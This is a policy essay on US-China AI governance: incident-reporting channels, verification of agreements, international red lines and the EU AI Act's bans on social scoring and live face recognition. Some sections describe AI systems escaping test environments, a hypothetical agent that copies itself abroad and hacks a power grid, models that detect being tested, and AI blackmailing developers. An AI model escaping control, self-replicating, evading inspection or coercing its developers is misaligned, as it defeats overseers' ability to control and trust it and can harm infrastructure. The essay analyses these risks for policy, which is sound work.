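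If the threshold for sending alerts through the channel is too low, officials will learn to ignore them, and if it is too high, warnings will come late. A recent case shows why the two sides may disagree about where to set it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have called the event minor, while Chinese officials would have seen an American system inside a government network.

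Contacts need to be available at any hour, with support from technical staff and permission to speak without waiting for a minister. Bessent led the American side of the negotiations, but a finance ministry isn't an obvious place to handle a computer intrusion. The two militaries have a crisis-communication group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The governments would have to decide which contact handles an AI system that breaks into a military network.

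A message should contain enough to help the other side find and stop the system, but not enough to help anyone copy it or repeat the intrusion. The recipient then has to answer. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister. The two governments had a way to talk, but no rule required either of them to answer, and China declined.

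### If a model escaped

Suppose an American company is testing a new AI agent. The agent finds a flaw in its test environment and copies itself to rented servers in Singapore. From there it breaks into a power company in Guangdong to get more computing power. Six hours later, Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to the American company's software, but they cannot tell whether the US government sent it.

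With a working channel, the American contact would send a first message as soon as Washington learned of the escape. The contact would explain that the system was acting without authorisation, list the addresses it was using and describe how to recognise its files. The Chinese contact would acknowledge the message within an agreed time, perhaps an hour, and report which networks the system had reached. Engineers on both sides could then shut down copies, and each government would tell its military what had happened. The Americans would keep sending updates until both sides agreed the incident was over.

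China might still doubt the message, since a government that had launched a cyberattack would also call it an accident. But Chinese engineers can check the addresses and file signatures, and if these let them remove the agent, the American explanation becomes more believable.

The announced plan has several gaps. The US government can only report what the company tells it, and companies may have little reason to hurry. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident put lives in imminent danger. A channel between two governments also leaves out Singapore, where the copies are running. If the model came from a Chinese laboratory that had published its weights, the laboratory might not know who was running it or be able to recall it.

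### Which research rivals can share

Bessent also wanted to exchange testing methods, which carries more risk than sending alerts. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined that kind of risk in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) by asking whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

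They concluded that two areas may be suitable for cooperation: research on verification, meaning methods for checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling an incident. Neither would help a rival much in building a stronger model. Both sides also need to understand a verification method before they can trust it, which is an argument for designing it together.

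Evaluations are harder to share. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires questions and answers that would themselves be useful to a weapons programme. Testers' techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities could also help a rival's developers. If two countries work together on software that both run, either could hide a weakness in it.

By these criteria, Bessent's plan is safe if the two sides compare procedures, such as how long before release to test a model and who has authority to stop it. It is much riskier if they exchange the tests themselves. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details, though he warned that distrust could hinder even that.

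There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety methods with a rival. In the 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. Jeffrey Ding found in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that rivals can easily share simple safety ideas, but that sharing complex systems requires close technical help, which may expose a country's own designs. Methods for controlling advanced AI probably count as complex.

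### Experts who meet without their governments

Experts from rival countries can test ideas in "track II" dialogues, where they do not officially represent their governments. The best known on this subject is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao. The group first met near Oxford in October 2023, then in Beijing, where they agreed on a list of red lines, and later in Venice and Shanghai.

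The scientists' Venice statement of September 2024 called for national AI safety authorities to agree on emergency preparations, including incident reporting. Two years later Trump and Xi announced an incident channel. This doesn't prove that the statement influenced them, because officials could have copied the nuclear hotline, an obvious model.

Better evidence comes from two meetings in Geneva in 2023, reported by the *Financial Times* in January 2024. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts there, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. Participants told the newspaper that their proposals had fed into discussions around the Bletchley Park summit. They have an interest in thinking their meetings mattered, but their account at least describes how the experts' proposals could reach officials.

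Historians have firmer evidence for the Cold War. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Soviet archives to argue that scientists' contacts with Western colleagues affected Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. Those archives took decades to open, and nobody can yet do the same work on China's AI policy.

Chinese academics usually need approval to attend such meetings and can expect to report back afterwards. That makes them useful messengers but limits what they can say about their own government. The dialogues have therefore produced far more on runaway AI than on police surveillance.

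### Checking whether the other side complies

Nothing the two governments have agreed so far depends on verification. Nobody can inspect a nuclear command system to confirm compliance with the Lima sentence, and an incident channel is useful even if each side sometimes stays silent. An agreement to test models before release, or to limit their size, would need verification, because a side that cheated could pull ahead.

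| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips, data centres and large training runs | Claims that contradict satellite images, sales records or leaks | Anything left out that nobody else can see |
| Inspections | Undeclared equipment or missing records at a known site | Secret sites; models that behave differently during tests |
| Monitoring of chips | Large training runs, or chips that have moved | Smuggled or domestically made chips without monitors |
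| Monitoring of data centres from outside | Construction, cooling equipment and power use | What the computers are doing |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception | Whatever staff are too frightened to report |

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, which helps inspectors. A centre with 100,000 advanced chips, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, draws 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. But satellite images cannot show whether a centre is training a dangerous model or running an online shop.

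*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of verification, concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Because the approaches overlap, a state trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once.

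Some of this technology does not exist yet, and some of the rest is untested against a determined opponent. The three approaches that rely on people are also likely to be weakest in an autocratic state. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run to foreign inspectors would risk prison, with no independent court to protect her.

Counting chips is difficult too. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China the year before, though the true figure could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. According to Bessent, by November 2026 China was ordering few of the American chips it could legally buy while it tried to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chips are many years behind, but a register based on American sales will still cover less of China's computing power each year, and it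 will not show which Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

Any limit based on the number of chips also goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

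Inspections are also limited because frontier models can detect when they are being tested, as Bengio told the UN's Global Dialogue. An inspector could run an agreed test correctly and still learn little about how the model behaves in use. For now, verification could probably support an agreement about very large data centres, but not a promise that the models inside them are safe.

### Human rights in the US-China talks

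China published a list of eight items after the September summit, including the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo, but human rights were not on it. They were also absent from the Chinese readout from Shenzhen. Trump may have raised them in private. During his 2017 visit to China, he and Xi had "a frank exchange of views on human rights issues", according to the White House.

It is hard to show that staying silent on human rights has helped the United States reach agreements on AI with China. According to the White House, Biden raised abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong at Woodside in 2023. Xi agreed to AI talks at the same meeting. In Lima a year later, Xi warned Biden that "democracy and human rights" was one of four red lines the United States must not challenge, but he still accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons. China evidently wanted both agreements enough to put up with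 criticism. Trump's talks have gone further than Biden's on incidents, but a warmer relationship and growing worry about AI explain that at least as well as his government's silence on rights.

The harm done by not mentioning surveillance is also easy to exaggerate. The "frank exchange" of 2017 did nothing to stop the mass detentions in Xinjiang, which were expanding that year, and a similar line in 2026 would probably not have reduced surveillance. But it would have given diplomats a recent statement to quote and shown other governments that they could bring up surveillance without losing the safety talks.

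A channel for reporting AI incidents between governments could harm users if nothing limits what can be sent through it. China's rules on generative AI treat subversive content as a safety problem. If China did the same here, it could report a chatbot's answers about Tiananmen Square as an AI incident and ask an American company who had requested them. The governments could prevent this without mentioning human rights, by limiting the channel to physical harm and intrusions into computer systems and by barring messages that identify users.

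## Choosing which uses to prohibit

The United States and China have agreed to report AI incidents to each other, but the agreement doesn't prohibit any uses of AI. Which uses a ban covers largely determines who will support it. Many police ministries would oppose a ban on face-recognition cameras because they want to keep theirs, but none wants software that copies itself onto other people's servers.

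### Bans on uses and bans on behaviours

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, divides red lines into bans on how people use AI and bans on how AI systems themselves behave. Under a ban on a use, police might own a system that can identify everyone in a square, but the law would forbid them to use it that way. Under a ban on a behaviour, developers must build the system so that it never does the forbidden thing, such as copying itself without permission or evading a shutdown, even if a user tells it to.

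Some bans can restrict either how people use AI or how the AI itself behaves. A rule on impersonation could forbid fraudsters to clone a voice, or it could require chatbots never to claim to be human. The post also suggests a behavioural ban on surveillance, under which an AI agent would refuse to track a neighbour's movements. That might restrain an ordinary customer, but it would not have helped Nikolay Glukhin, the protester whom Moscow police caught with face-recognition cameras, because a police force can buy software without such a refusal built in.

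Bans on AI behaviours appeal to governments that resist bans on uses, mainly because the restrictions fall on someone else. A ban on mass surveillance would take a tool away from the governments that have to agree to it, whereas a ban on self-copying systems would restrict a small number of developers, most of them in the United States and China. Nearly every other country would give up nothing. A ban on self-copying also implies no criticism of how anyone governs, and a one-party state has at least as much reason as a democracy to fear a system that nobody can switch off.

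Whether governments accept a ban on a use of AI may depend largely on whether the state itself is the user. Almost every government would accept a ban on using AI to make sexual images of children. Democracies also defend uses of their own. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that barred the use of its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the company refused to drop those limits, according to the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement.

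Support for behavioural bans could also shrink once they require sacrifices. In 2024, companies and governments had little to lose from a ban on AI that improves itself. Such a ban would now be a bigger sacrifice for companies that want AI to help build its successors, and for governments that want those companies to win.

### The main proposals

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) and UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) deal with uses of AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists wrote in Beijing, deals almost entirely with the behaviour of AI systems. The Global Call covers both uses and behaviour.

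| | UN human rights office, September 2021 | UNESCO, November 2021 | Beijing statement, March 2024 | Global Call, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The office of Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner | 24 independent experts, then government negotiators | Scientists and governance experts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society |
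| Supporters | Issued on the office's own authority | All 193 member states, including China and Russia | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and others | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations |
| Items listed | Bans on social scoring by governments and on sorting people by discriminatory criteria; a pause on face recognition in public | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Unapproved self-copying or self-improvement; power-seeking; help with weapons of mass destruction; serious autonomous cyberattacks; deceiving designers or regulators | Ten examples, six of uses and four of behaviours, none formally endorsed |
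| Legal force | None | None; states apply it voluntarily | None | None |

Bachelet wanted states to ban AI applications that can never comply with human rights law, and to impose a moratorium on the sale and use of other high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. Before using remote biometric recognition in public places, authorities would have to show that they met privacy standards and that the technology had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. A moratorium is easier for a police force to accept than a ban because it can end. But engineers can satisfy the condition on accuracy, and a government with weak privacy law could declare the other conditions met.

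Her successor, Volker Türk, has shifted the focus towards how AI systems behave. In *HRC63* (2026), his opening statement to the UN Human Rights Council that September, he said that AI which escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers is "too powerful". He asked the countries that host AI and those in its supply chain, a much smaller group than the UN's membership, to agree on red lines with independent verification. He also called for a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. He criticised digital surveillance in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia but did not propose a red line on it.

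UNESCO's text goes further on surveillance than anything else that China has accepted. It says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The Global Call describes this as a call for prohibition. That is a slight overstatement, because the sentence does not call for a law and the text does not define "social scoring" or "mass surveillance".

UNESCO's record of the negotiations, the *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), suggests that the sentence survived partly because governments saw little danger in it. They argued for hours over other paragraphs, but the report records no dispute about surveillance or social scoring and never mentions China by name. Russia and Iran tried and failed to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights". Russia also objected to the term "gender diversity" and to the protection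 of whistleblowers, and it persuaded the other states to add that they would apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis".

The sentence on mass surveillance was more useful in Europe. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) praised it and criticized the European Commission's draft AI law for lacking similar language. Campaigners can use a voluntary text to point out gaps in a draft law where legislators have to listen to them.

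The Beijing scientists proposed more oversight measures than either UN text. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size, and a country could sell AI abroad only if an international audit found that its rules met global standards. The scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials the day after drafting it, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That did not commit the officials to anything, but it is hard to imagine them welcoming a list of prohibitions that began with police cameras.

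### What makes a red line workable

An absolute ban makes sense only if the harm is severe, since governments can handle lesser harms through ordinary regulation. The ban's wording must be clear enough for rivals to agree on whether someone has broken it. Outsiders need a way to observe violations. The ban also needs broad support, especially from the states able to break it.

The post on the OECD's website suggests making a rule clear by starting with one case that everyone accepts and one that nobody accepts, then using examples to narrow the grey area between them. Power-seeking is hard to define because an AI agent that rents extra computing power may be gathering influence or just finishing the job its user gave it. Self-copying is easier to define because it is a specific action with a visible result.

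| | Severity | Clarity | Observability | Breadth of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Serious for the people affected, but not a global disaster | Low without a definition, since banks also score people | Fairly high: people notice when they cannot buy a ticket | All UNESCO members on paper |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Could kill hundreds of millions of people | High for the final decision, low for software that advises on it | Very low | The United States, China, Britain and France |
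| Self-replicating systems | Possibly catastrophic, though experts disagree | Fairly high for copying, low for "improvement" | Moderate: tests before release, traces after an escape | Scientists from rival countries, but no joint commitment by governments |

Violations of the nuclear rule are hard to observe, yet it is the only one of the three rules that the American and Chinese presidents have jointly endorsed, because each country has its own reason to comply. Violations of a ban on social scoring are fairly easy to see, but a government that finds scoring useful can continue openly. Observability therefore matters most when a state is tempted to cheat and other states are willing to act on what they find.

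Self-replication falls between the two. No developer wants to lose a model, but competition gives companies a reason to skimp on precautions. Escapes do leave traces. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). This was an escape, not self-replication, but a runaway copy would also leave traces because it would have to run on somebody's computers.

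The definition still needs work. The Beijing statement would forbid a system to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Some software agents already start extra copies of themselves to divide up a task, and it is unclear whether a user who clicked "allow" at the start has approved every copy. A narrower rule against copying onto computers that the operator does not control would cover the dangerous cases and still allow ordinary products. Of the three candidates, that rule seems the best subject for a new agreement, because the nuclear promise already exists and a ban on social scoring would mainly bind governments that do not want to use social scoring.

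### The end-of-2026 deadline

The journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at the UN in September 2025. It urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed it at the start, according to Armangau in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*. The list of supporters has since grown and includes the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

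The campaign also set an easier goal for the same date, which was for states to propose a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or for a group of willing ministers to launch treaty talks themselves. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of either.

The steps meant to lead there had also failed. The campaign hoped that the New Delhi summit would endorse some initial red lines and that the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva would list more. The New Delhi declaration banned nothing, and the Dialogue's co-chairs named no red lines in their summary. In consultations before the Dialogue, many governments put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*.

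The campaign did get officials talking. It contacted diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. According to the organisers, the same six dangers came up every time:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- threats to children's safety

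Mass surveillance and social scoring are missing, even though the Global Call gives them as an example and most governments represented at the workshops were democracies. They were left out without any objection from China.

On 24 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council this meant common baselines for frontier systems, shared ways of checking risks and independent oversight. His request in effect moves the campaign's deadline to late 2027. He also asks for less than the campaign does, because a baseline can be a testing standard that doesn't prohibit any use.

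### Objections to red lines

Critics say that many proposed bans are too vague to check. The Global Call's example on persuasion, for instance, would prohibit systems that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and manipulate large populations, and a government could argue about each part for years. Supporters reply that experts can sharpen the definitions, and that developers should then have to prove their systems will stay within the limits, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that it is safe before switching it on.

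The reply works for self-copying, but it relies on proof that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot provide, as the post on the OECD's website concedes. If applied strictly, the rule would halt much of frontier AI until someone invents a better method. Some supporters would welcome that, but the governments of the United States and China show no sign of agreeing to it. A workable first agreement would probably have to accept good evidence from tests instead of proof, and therefore some risk.

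Bans could also protect the countries already in the lead. The 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Global Call cites as a success, let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members gave up the right to build them. India has refused to join for that reason. The Beijing scientists' plan for audits could have a similar effect if American and Chinese experts wrote the standards and other countries had to meet them to sell their products. The scientists also wanted broad access to AI's benefits, though they did not say who would pay for it.

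Whether a ban would entrench those already ahead in AI depends on how it works. A ban on releasing self-copying systems treats every country alike and restricts the leading AI countries first, since they are the most likely to build such systems. A licensing scheme that only rich companies can afford would entrench those companies. Developing countries could reasonably demand seats on the auditing body before agreeing to any audits.

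Rights groups complain that lists of future catastrophes leave out people whom AI is already harming. Global Partners Digital, which had asked the Dialogue for bans on harmful present-day uses, says these uses "reduce individuals to objects of control". The organisers of the Global Call can answer that their examples include surveillance and the safety of children. But the workshops support the complaint, because surveillance dropped out as soon as participants looked for common ground. Negotiators will not necessarily give every danger on a list equal attention, so groups that care most about surveillance would do better to seek a separate text, even if fewer states sign it.

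### China's social credit policies and the UNESCO text

China's social credit system may be a less obvious test of UNESCO's sentence on social scoring than it seems. Researchers who read the regulations, such as Vincent Brussee in *Social Credit* (2023) and Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, have found no national score for each citizen, though many people outside China believe that the government assigns one and uses AI to adjust it. The researchers describe a loose collection of government records, blacklists and local experiments, much of it aimed at companies that break regulations or fail to pay their debts. Most of it runs on ordinary databases and paperwork rather than AI.

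Some parts of China's social credit system do harm people. The courts keep a national blacklist of people who have not complied with judgments and bar them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. By mid-2019 the authorities had blocked about 27 million attempts to buy air tickets. The journalist Liu Hu discovered in 2017 that he could not book a flight, after a court had ruled against him for defamation and rejected his apology. A few cities also tried numerical scores. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each adult with 1,000 points and added or deducted points for conduct such as volunteering or traffic offences.

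It is hard to say whether any of this breaches the UNESCO text. The text covers only AI systems, so a list maintained by a court clerk probably falls outside it. A blacklist is also not literally a score, although the EU's legal definition of social scoring covers classifying people as well as scoring them. China can therefore accept the sentence and keep nearly all of its existing practices. The central government told local officials to stop penalising people without a legal basis in December 2020, but that was eleven months before UNESCO adopted its recommendation, so the recommendation was not the cause.

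A ban on mass surveillance is much harder for China. When UNESCO adopted the text, China had 16 of the world's 20 most heavily surveilled cities by one count, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. UNESCO's spokeswoman for the guidelines did not name any country. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reported that a police platform in Xinjiang collected data on residents and flagged some of them for investigation because of lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. That platform is closer to the popular idea of social scoring than anything in the social credit system.

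China does not appear to have explained publicly how such practices fit the UNESCO text, but its domestic law suggests a likely justification. The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect three weeks before UNESCO's vote, allows cameras and identification equipment in public places where public security requires them. China could therefore describe its practices as necessary policing rather than "mass surveillance", and because UNESCO never defined that term, Chinese officials do not have to defend the distinction. A rule forbidding police to flag people for investigation because of ordinary, lawful behaviour would have made the practices much harder to justify, but China would also have been much less likely to accept it.

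## Writing a prohibition that can be applied

The European Union's AI Act is far more precise than UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance. Article 5, the most detailed set of AI bans in force, specifies who may not do what, where and for which purpose. Regulators can apply rules this specific, but police forces and companies can also learn from the definitions what they may still do.

### The ten bans

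Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) covers these eight in about 135 pages. Two newer bans, on sexual images, have applied since 2 December 2026.

| What Article 5 bans | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by deception or by techniques they cannot perceive | Must distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm |
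| Exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same test of harm |
| Social scoring | Treatment must be unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated part of life |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality; predictions about places are allowed |
| Building face-recognition databases from pictures on the internet or security cameras | Only untargeted collection |
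| Inferring emotions | Only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Police may label and filter images they hold lawfully |
| Live remote biometric identification by police in public places | Three permitted purposes |
| Making intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Only realistic images |
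| Making child sexual abuse material | Exceptions for work such as criminal investigations |

Several of the limits suit the governments that negotiated them. For example, Article 5 bans employers from using AI to read workers' emotions but does not stop border guards from using it on travellers.

### Proving social scoring

To show that someone has broken the ban on social scoring, an authority has to establish three things:

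1. A company or public body put an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system rated or sorted people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
3. The result led, or could lead, to worse treatment that was unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

The Commission gives the example of a town that uses AI to rate how trustworthy its residents are. The town marks residents down for late library books, rubbish put out on the wrong day and too little volunteering, then withdraws benefits from those with low scores. Article 5 forbids this. An insurer may still charge a driver more if a device in the car recorded speeding, as long as the increase is proportionate, because the data and the penalty both concern driving.

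The Chinese city of Rongcheng also gave residents points for volunteering. If an AI system had kept the scores and they had affected access to services, the scheme would look much like the Commission's example. China's national blacklist of people who ignore court judgments is a harder case. Even if AI software compiled the list, China could argue that a flight ban is connected to an unpaid debt. A European regulator would then have to reply that the penalty was disproportionate, but they would at least be arguing about a defined question.

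Two features of the ban would be useful in a treaty. First, it applies whenever the AI output played a "sufficiently important role" in producing the score, even if the AI system was not the only cause of the bad treatment, so an agency cannot escape the ban by having an official approve each score. Second, when a regulator investigates, the company or agency must show that its scoring is legitimate, which matters because outside inspectors rarely have the data to prove that it isn't.

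It would also be risky to copy the ban's exemption for evaluations that serve a specific purpose and comply with EU and national law. Within the EU, judges can set aside a national law that conflicts with EU law. Under a treaty without courts that have this power, an autocratic government could legalise its scoring system by passing a statute.

### Proving unlawful live identification

The police ban has more elements:

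- Someone used the system for law enforcement. Selling it to the police is not covered.
- The system identified people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database.
- It did so live, or nearly live.
- The place was open to the public.
- The use was not strictly necessary for a permitted purpose, or the police did not meet the conditions for it.

A publicly accessible place can be privately owned and may require a ticket. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, whether a place is publicly accessible depends on the facts, so police cannot evade the ban by putting up a sign. The boundaries of these places are less clear. Hojsík, Ódor and other members of the European Parliament (2024) asked the Commission in a written question where public space ends around schools, for example.

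Whether the ban applies depends largely on when police identify people. According to the Act's recitals (its explanatory notes), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, police cannot escape the ban by adding a short delay. But the ban does not apply if they record a march and identify the marchers after a "significant delay". The recitals do not specify a number of minutes or hours.

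Police first identified Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow protester, from pictures on Telegram. Article 5 would not have stopped that, because the pictures already existed, but it would have forbidden the police to catch him with live cameras in the metro a week later. A metro station is open to the public, and failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration is far too minor an offence to qualify for an exception.

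The Act treats later identification from recordings as "high-risk" instead of banning it. Police will need a link to a crime and, in most cases, approval from a judge or independent authority. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules on such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, general data protection law is the main EU limit on identifying people in a crowd this way.

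### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

The Commission proposed only four bans in April 2021. The ban on live identification by police already had exceptions, which members of the European Parliament spent two years trying to remove.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Banned for everyone, with no exceptions | Banned for police, with three exceptions |
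| Crimes that justify searching for a suspect | 32 types, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | None | 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Identification from recordings | Allowed as high-risk | Banned, unless a judge approved a search linked to a serious crime | Allowed as high-risk |

Parliament's version was close to a total ban, but the national governments would not accept it. During the talks, Parliament considered allowing limited police use in return for concessions elsewhere (Biometric Update, *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*). They reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of almost continuous negotiation (Biometric Update, *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*). Parliament in effect gave up a strict rule on one police tool in exchange for a longer list of bans. The final law prohibits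 collecting faces from the internet, reading emotions at work, inferring sensitive traits and predicting crime from personality, none of which the Commission had proposed banning.

The final law permits live identification for three purposes:

1. Finding missing people, or specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. Preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
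3. Finding or identifying a suspect in one of the 16 listed types of crime, which include murder, rape, drug trafficking and sabotage.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 33*, the drafters started from the 32 offences in the EU's arrest-warrant rules and kept those for which live identification was most likely to be necessary and proportionate. This list is safer than the UN Cybercrime Convention's test for a serious crime, which depends only on the maximum sentence. Under that test, a government can make criticism of itself a serious crime by raising the sentence for it. Under Article 5, the offence must also be on the list. But legal scholars on Verfassungsblog, a German law blog, call the exceptions vague, and a country can define words such as "sabotage" and "terrorism" broadly enough to cover a great deal.

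Police must also follow a procedure. A national law must first allow live identification, so the ban has no exceptions in a country without such a law. Police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and limit the search to particular people, places and times, according to the recitals on DATUREX's site. A judge or an independent authority must approve the use. In an emergency, police may start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. They may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the software's output.

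The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, even if a private contractor operates them. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, a police force investigating a crime is covered, but an intelligence agency may run the same software on the same street to gather intelligence. If the agency hands the system to the police, the Act applies again. Outsiders can seldom tell why an agency is using a system. The journalists' group Investigate Europe reported in 2025, from records of closed meetings, that France had led the push for this exclusion.

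### The case for exceptions and the case for a full ban

Police forces argue that live identification does what officers with photographs have always done, only faster. London's Metropolitan Police, which is outside the EU's rules, credited it with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Officers might have found some of those people without it, but probably not all. Governments also defend its use in emergencies. In June 2023 the centre-right group in the European Parliament tried to keep exceptions for missing children and terrorist attacks, but lost the vote. It is difficult to tell the parents of an abducted child that the law forbids police from using a station's cameras to look for her.

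EDRi (European Digital Rights), a network of digital rights groups, and Amnesty International wanted a full ban. They argue that a camera has to scan everyone's face to find one person, and that this discourages people from protesting. They also fear that equipment installed for rare emergencies will later serve other purposes, since changing the target takes only a new list of faces. Amnesty criticised the December 2023 deal for leaving out a full ban and said this would set a damaging precedent worldwide.

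The police have a good argument for searching for a few dangerous people at particular times, but a much weaker one for permanent cameras, which the law's limits on time and place should rule out. The rights groups' fear about equipment is realistic, since Hungary allowed police in 2025 to use face recognition against people attending banned Pride marches. The EU's compromise therefore depends on judges who are willing to refuse permission. In Russia, where the courts upheld Glukhin's fine, a ban with the same exceptions would protect very few people.

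### How many alerts are wrong

Suppose police scan a crowd of 100,000 people that includes 10 they are looking for. The software finds 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- Share of alerts that are correct: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

Officers who stopped everyone the system flagged would stop about eleven innocent people for each wanted one, because the tiny error rate applies to nearly the whole crowd, while the 90% applies to only ten people.

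Early systems did perform this badly. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police received 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 (93%) were wrong. The technology has since improved a lot. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests of the software used by the London and South Wales forces. At the recommended setting, the software found 89% of the people it was supposed to find, and how often it gave false alerts depended on the length of the watchlist. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts.

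The table applies these rates to the same crowd, assuming nine correct alerts each time.

| | Rate of false alerts | False alerts per 100,000 people | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 8% |
| Laboratory test, watchlist of 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 17 | 35% |
| Laboratory test, watchlist of 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1.7 | 84% |
| London police, 2024–25 | About 1 in 300,000 | 0.3 | 97% |

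A rate of 0.1% is therefore out of date for a good system with a short list. The London figures are incomplete because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, although ten cases are too few to prove bias.

In the laboratory's tests, a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false alerts. A police force that compared a crowd with a national identity database would lose much of the accuracy that London reports, or would have to set the software so strictly that it missed more of the people the police were looking for. The Act's requirement that police use a database suited to each search protects people from being misidentified as well as from being tracked.

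The exceptions also determine how often police can scan. In a place with 100,000 visitors a day, cameras check 1.2 million faces a year if the city allows one day-long search a month, and 36.5 million if it leaves them on every day. With a false alert rate of 0.1%, that produces about 1,200 false alerts a year in the first case and 36,500 in the second. Better software reduces both numbers, but nearly everyone scanned is still someone the police had no reason to look for.

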